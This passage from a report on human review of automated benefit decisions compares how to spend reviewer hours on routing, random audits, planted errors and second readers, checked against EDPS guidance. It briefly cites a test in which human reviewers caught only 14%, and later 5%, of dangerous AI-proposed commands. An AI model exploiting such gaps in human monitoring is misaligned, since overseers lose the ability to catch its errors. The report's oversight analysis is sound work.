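It is fairer to tell reviewers that tests happen, how often, and what the results are for, without revealing which cases are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful, which is an advantage as long as the testing continues, because they have to be just as careful with the real cases. Realistic planted errors also help with trust, because people are more likely to accept a low score if they agree that they should have spotted them.

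### What to do after a low score

A low score could have several causes, so the office should look at which errors reviewers missed, and when, before deciding what to change. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a person to blame.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers miss the same cases | The file hides or lacks the evidence | Redesign the file |
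| Misses rise late in the shift or when the queue is long | Workload | Smaller quotas and more breaks |
| First answers are right, but people switch to the machine's | Too much trust in the machine, or pressure to agree | How managers treat overrides |
| One reviewer misses far more than the others over many cases | Skill or effort | Training and a retest, with a check of that person's earlier approvals |

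The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, and rest periods after demanding decisions. With a fixed staff, a lower maximum leaves some cases unread. The benefits office could spend ten minutes on each of the 3,000 refusals, or 15 minutes on each of 2,000. The smaller group contains two-thirds as many errors, so to correct more errors in total, reviewers would have to catch more than 1.5 times the share they catch at ten minutes. If they caught 30% at ten minutes, they would need to catch more than 45% at 15.

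If a competent reviewer needs more time than the process allows, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends dropping the approval queue and letting the system act only within limits people set in advance, such as never refusing a claim with conflicting income records. The benefits office would then have to treat decisions within those limits as automated.

In some cases the office should stop the system. Leaving aside the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, the share of decisions that are still wrong after review is

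error rate × miss rate.

If 4% of a system's refusals are wrong and reviewers miss 40% of those errors, 1.6% of refusals are wrong and go uncorrected. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, the same reviewers would let through 4%, even though their catch rate hadn't changed. The EDPS argues that an organisation shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly, and that staff who halt a system shouldn't face reprisals.

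The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as deciding cases by hand, and agreeing in advance how long it can last while developers fix the fault. The benefits office doesn't have enough hours to decide every refusal by hand, so it should arrange extra staff before it needs them. Otherwise, reviewers may hesitate to stop the system, even when they see a good reason to, because stopping it would cause a backlog.

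## Dividing a fixed number of hours among the tools

The benefits office has 500 reviewer hours a month for 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. An hour spent on one tool isn't available for another, so the office has to compare what an hour on each would achieve. The figures that follow are illustrative, and a real office would replace them with its own.

### Five plans

| Plan | Wrong decisions that reviewers see | Share they catch | Corrected, out of 200 |
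|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 cases for 3 minutes each | 200 | 14% | 28 |
| Read 2,000 random cases for 15 minutes each | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Read 2,000 routed cases for 15 minutes each | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Have two people each read the same 1,000 routed cases for 15 minutes | 70 | 72% | 50 |
| Mixed plan: 1,600 routed cases, 300 audited cases and 100 planted errors, at 15 minutes each | 90 | 60% | 54 |

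The 14% comes from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, and the 60% is the catch rate from the examples with second reviewers. The 72% is the catch rate for two readers if their misses have a correlation of 0.5 and either reader can correct a decision.

Reading everything quickly does slightly better than reading a random fifth carefully. A formula from search theory in *Counting the Bandages* helps explain this. If a file contains an error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

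1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the average time it takes to find one. If reviewers catch 60% in 15 minutes, *T* is about 16 minutes, and they would catch 17% in three minutes, close to the 14% in the table. The first few minutes on a file are the most productive, so an office with no idea where its errors are should spread its time thinly.

This assumes that people stay equally attentive, which they may not do over hundreds of files. At the 5% rate that Anthropic's testers managed late in a session, three-minute reviews would correct only 10 errors. Such reviews could also give a false impression of human control. The EDPS advises treating a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

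When routing is good, the office should concentrate its time on the routed cases. If the 2,000 routed cases hold half the errors, each is four times as likely to be wrong as a released case. By the same formula, the office should not check released cases until it has spent about 23 minutes on each routed case.

An office without a usable routing score could spend ten minutes on each of the 3,000 refusals. The formula gives a catch rate of 46%, or about 55 corrections, nearly as many as with routing. A person would also judge every refusal before it took effect, though nobody would look for the 80 wrong approvals.

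### When the ranking changes

Two of the least certain assumptions are how well routing works and how much people catch in three minutes. Wang's test of small language models gives lower figures for routing. When Wang ranked answers by a combination of measures of the models' outputs, the most suspicious 10% contained about 22% of the errors, and the most suspicious 20% contained 38%.

| Plan | Original assumptions | Routing as in Wang's test | Three-minute catch rate of 30% |
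|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every case | 28 | 28 | 60 |
| 2,000 random cases | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2,000 routed cases | 60 | 46 | 60 |
| Two readers on 1,000 routed cases | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Mixed plan | 54 | 38 | 54 |

Weaker routing reduces the gains but doesn't change which option ranks higher. Reading 2,000 routed cases does worse than three-minute reviews only if those cases contain less than about 23% of the errors, which is barely better than choosing at random.

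Three-minute reviews do better than the mixed plan once their catch rate reaches 27%, and as well as reading 2,000 routed cases at 30%. Reviewers might reach these rates if most errors were visible at a glance, for example because the screen showed the payroll record's date beside the claim's date.

Assigning two readers to each case works best when errors are highly concentrated. If the 1,000 most suspicious cases held more than about 42% of all errors, and the top 2,000 still held half, reading the 1,000 twice would correct the most errors.

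Reviewers can't always correct the errors in their queue. *Risk Is Not Review Value* ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, by risk alone and by the likely value of a review, and selected the top 144 from each ranking. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 answers in the risk queue, compared with about 102 in the value queue. The value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because these tended to be harder to correct. An office that judged its plan only by the number of corrections could neglect serious errors in the same way.

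Routing can improve as reviewers' verdicts accumulate. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, simulated this with the records of 136 cancer patients. A language model judged when each patient had started a new line of treatment. The method grouped the model's judgements with similar ones that clinicians had already checked, then gave priority to patients whose judgements had the least support. To reduce the share of all patients with an uncorrected error to 5%, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients with this method, 62.2% when the model's stated confidence set the order, and 81.9% when the order was random.

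The simulation treated the clinicians' verdicts as correct. Errors were also far more common than in the benefits office, since even someone who already knew which patients had errors would have needed to review 29.8% of all patients. With about 54 corrections a month, the office would take much longer to learn which kinds of decision go wrong.

### Correct decisions that reviewers change

The totals so far leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions they read, the mixed plan would introduce about 76 errors a month and correct 54. Reading 2,000 routed cases would introduce 95 and correct 60.

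In the mixed plan, a 15-minute second look at each of the 130 proposed changes, preferably with a call to the claimant or employer, would take about 32 hours. The office could free that time by dropping the 130 least suspicious cases from the queue, and would lose only about two corrections by doing so.

The US Social Security Administration reviews many state decisions to grant disability benefits before they take effect. It completed 358,000 of these reviews in the 2024 fiscal year, at a direct cost of about $60 million, or roughly $170 each, according to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. Reviewers sent back about 4% of the decisions for correction, and about 1.6%, or 5,700, changed. The agency expects some 2,500 of those changes not to survive appeals, so even reviews this expensive produce many changes that don't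 last.

The agency estimates that the programme saves about $12 for every dollar it costs, including the cost of appeals. But the programme reviews only decisions in the claimant's favour, so it can't find wrongful refusals. If the benefits office judged its plan by money saved, it would have a reason to move reviewers from refusals to approvals, even though more of its refusals than approvals are wrong.

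### What the mixed plan measures

The mixed plan corrects six fewer errors a month than reading 2,000 routed cases would. In return, the office learns roughly how many errors it releases and what share its reviewers catch. Without these figures, it couldn't tell whether 60 corrections meant that reviewers caught 60% of 100 errors or 30% of 200.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors among released cases:

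error rate among released cases = overall error rate × share of errors not routed ÷ share of cases not routed.

For the mixed plan, the error rate among released decisions is 2% × 55% ÷ 84%, or 1.3%, which is about 110 of the 8,400 released. A real office wouldn't know the overall error rate or the share of errors its routing missed, so it would estimate the released errors from the audit. In a typical month, 4 of the 300 audited cases would be wrong, which is consistent with anything from about 30 to 280 released errors. After a year of similar results, the range would narrow to about 80 to 145 a month.

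If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Dividing the 54 real corrections by 60% gives about 90 errors in the routed queue. Adding the 110 released errors brings the total to about 200, so the office can estimate that its routing sends about 45% of all errors to reviewers. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

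Auditors miss errors too, so the office should put some of the planted errors in the audit. The US tax agency, the IRS, audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), by the federal spending watchdog GAO, adjusting for what examiners missed raised the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, the examiners had found only about half of the unreported tax. The IRS had not analysed why they missed so much.

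The IRS divides its audits in much the same way as the mixed plan. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 returns a year chosen at random within groups, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. It uses the random audits both to estimate unreported tax and to train a model that helps choose the suspicious returns. In tests on past data, auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment gave badly biased estimates of the total. Adding a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

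Henderson and colleagues also designed a combined method, in which riskier returns have a higher but known chance of selection. Weighting the results by those chances removes the bias. The method recovered about as much tax as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. The benefits office could combine its routing and audit this way, but two separate samples would be easier to run and explain.

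Using part of a review budget for measurement can sometimes increase net corrections. *PairAudit* (2026) describes a test on network-attack data in which changing which cases were reviewed without first auditing the change led to 863 net corrections. Using part of the same budget to audit the change before deciding whether to adopt it led to 1,097. The benefits office could likewise compare a new routing rule with the old one on a few cases before switching.

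### Which tools help with which failures

The plans differ in how many errors they correct and in what kinds of failure they can deal with. Some errors are isolated slips, while others are systematic and affect every case of a certain kind.

| Tool | Isolated slip | Systematic error | Tired reviewer | Missing input | Pressure to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Helps if the system is unsure | Misses confident errors | Little help | Helps if it checks for required facts | Little help |
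| Case file with evidence first | Helps | Helps if the evidence contradicts the system | Some help | Reveals the gap | Little help |
| Blind second reviewer | Helps | Little help with the same file | Helps | Little help without new evidence | Helps if the second person is free of the pressure |
| Random audit | Seldom reaches the case | Helps most if the error is common | Little help | Helps if auditors can contact people | Can reveal the resulting errors |
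| Decision log | Little help | Finds other affected cases | Can reveal faster approvals | Preserves what the system received | Can reveal approvals without reading |
| Planted errors | Little help | Covers only known kinds | Measures the decline | Helps if planted files have gaps | Can reveal a low catch rate |

These entries are judgements, because researchers have mostly studied the tools separately and on different kinds of work. None of the tools removes pressure to approve. An audit or a set of planted errors may reveal its effects, but managers still have to change the targets and protect people who disagree with the system.

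### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework with at least three layers of human oversight:

- In *real-time oversight*, someone changes or stops an individual output before it does harm.
- In *systemic oversight*, someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people work with it.
- In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

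One example is a system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio can cause transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager who receives a warning about a recording can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in scores between groups and can stop the scoring. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment and can also stop the system.

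In the mixed plan, 400 of the 500 hours go to real-time oversight. The audit takes 75 hours and supports systemic oversight, but the plan includes no time for a developer to fix what the auditors find. The remaining 25 hours go to planted errors, which test the reviewers themselves. The plan also leaves no time for compliance work, such as checking that claimants receive the legal safeguards when no person has judged their case.

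The framework doesn't include a method for dividing hours between the layers, but it can reveal tasks that nobody is responsible for. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They themselves applied the template to four fields, but did not test whether using it reduces errors.

### Checking the plan against the EDPS checklist

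The EDPS checklist of May 2026 covers the review of cases and the organisation around it. The mixed plan meets some, but not all, of its main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Mixed plan |
|---|---|
| Plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly people respond | Met by the planted errors |
| Audit a sample of logs that includes different outcomes | Met if the 300 cases include refusals and approvals |
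| Report measures such as the error detection rate to management | The plan supplies the figures, but someone has to report them |
| Set a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during reviews | Possible, at 28 cases in seven hours |
| Have more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects | Not met |
| Test people's decisions without the system's help | Partly met if reviewers answer before they see the machine's decision |
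| Train reviewers and senior managers | No time set aside |
| Commission independent outside audits | Not included |
| Let affected people appeal and give feedback | No time set aside |
| Let reviewers halt the whole system without reprisals | Needs a formal rule and a fallback |

The audit covers 3.6% of released cases, well below the checklist's example of 10%, but this has little effect on its precision. The lack of a second reviewer is a more serious gap. The office doesn't have enough hours to read every decision twice, so it would have to reserve second readings for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

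The office could fill some of the other gaps without giving up much. Training each of 12 reviewers for two hours a month would take 24 hours, the time needed to read 96 cases. If the office freed that time by dropping the least suspicious cases from the queue, it would lose only one or two corrections.

The checklist warns against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention. This warning is harder to apply because the EDPS doesn't define "frequent". Counting corrections can understate how often intervention is needed. In the mixed plan, 200 of 10,000 decisions need correcting but reviewers correct only 54, and reviewers who approved everything would correct none. The office should therefore apply the warning to its estimated error rate, separately for refusals and approvals. It might stop automating refusals, 4% of which are wrong, and continue automating approvals.

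Correcting the system may achieve more than reassigning reviewers. In the earlier audit example, outdated payroll records caused about 50 wrong refusals a month. Making the system check the date of each record would prevent nearly as many errors as reviewers correct in 400 hours.
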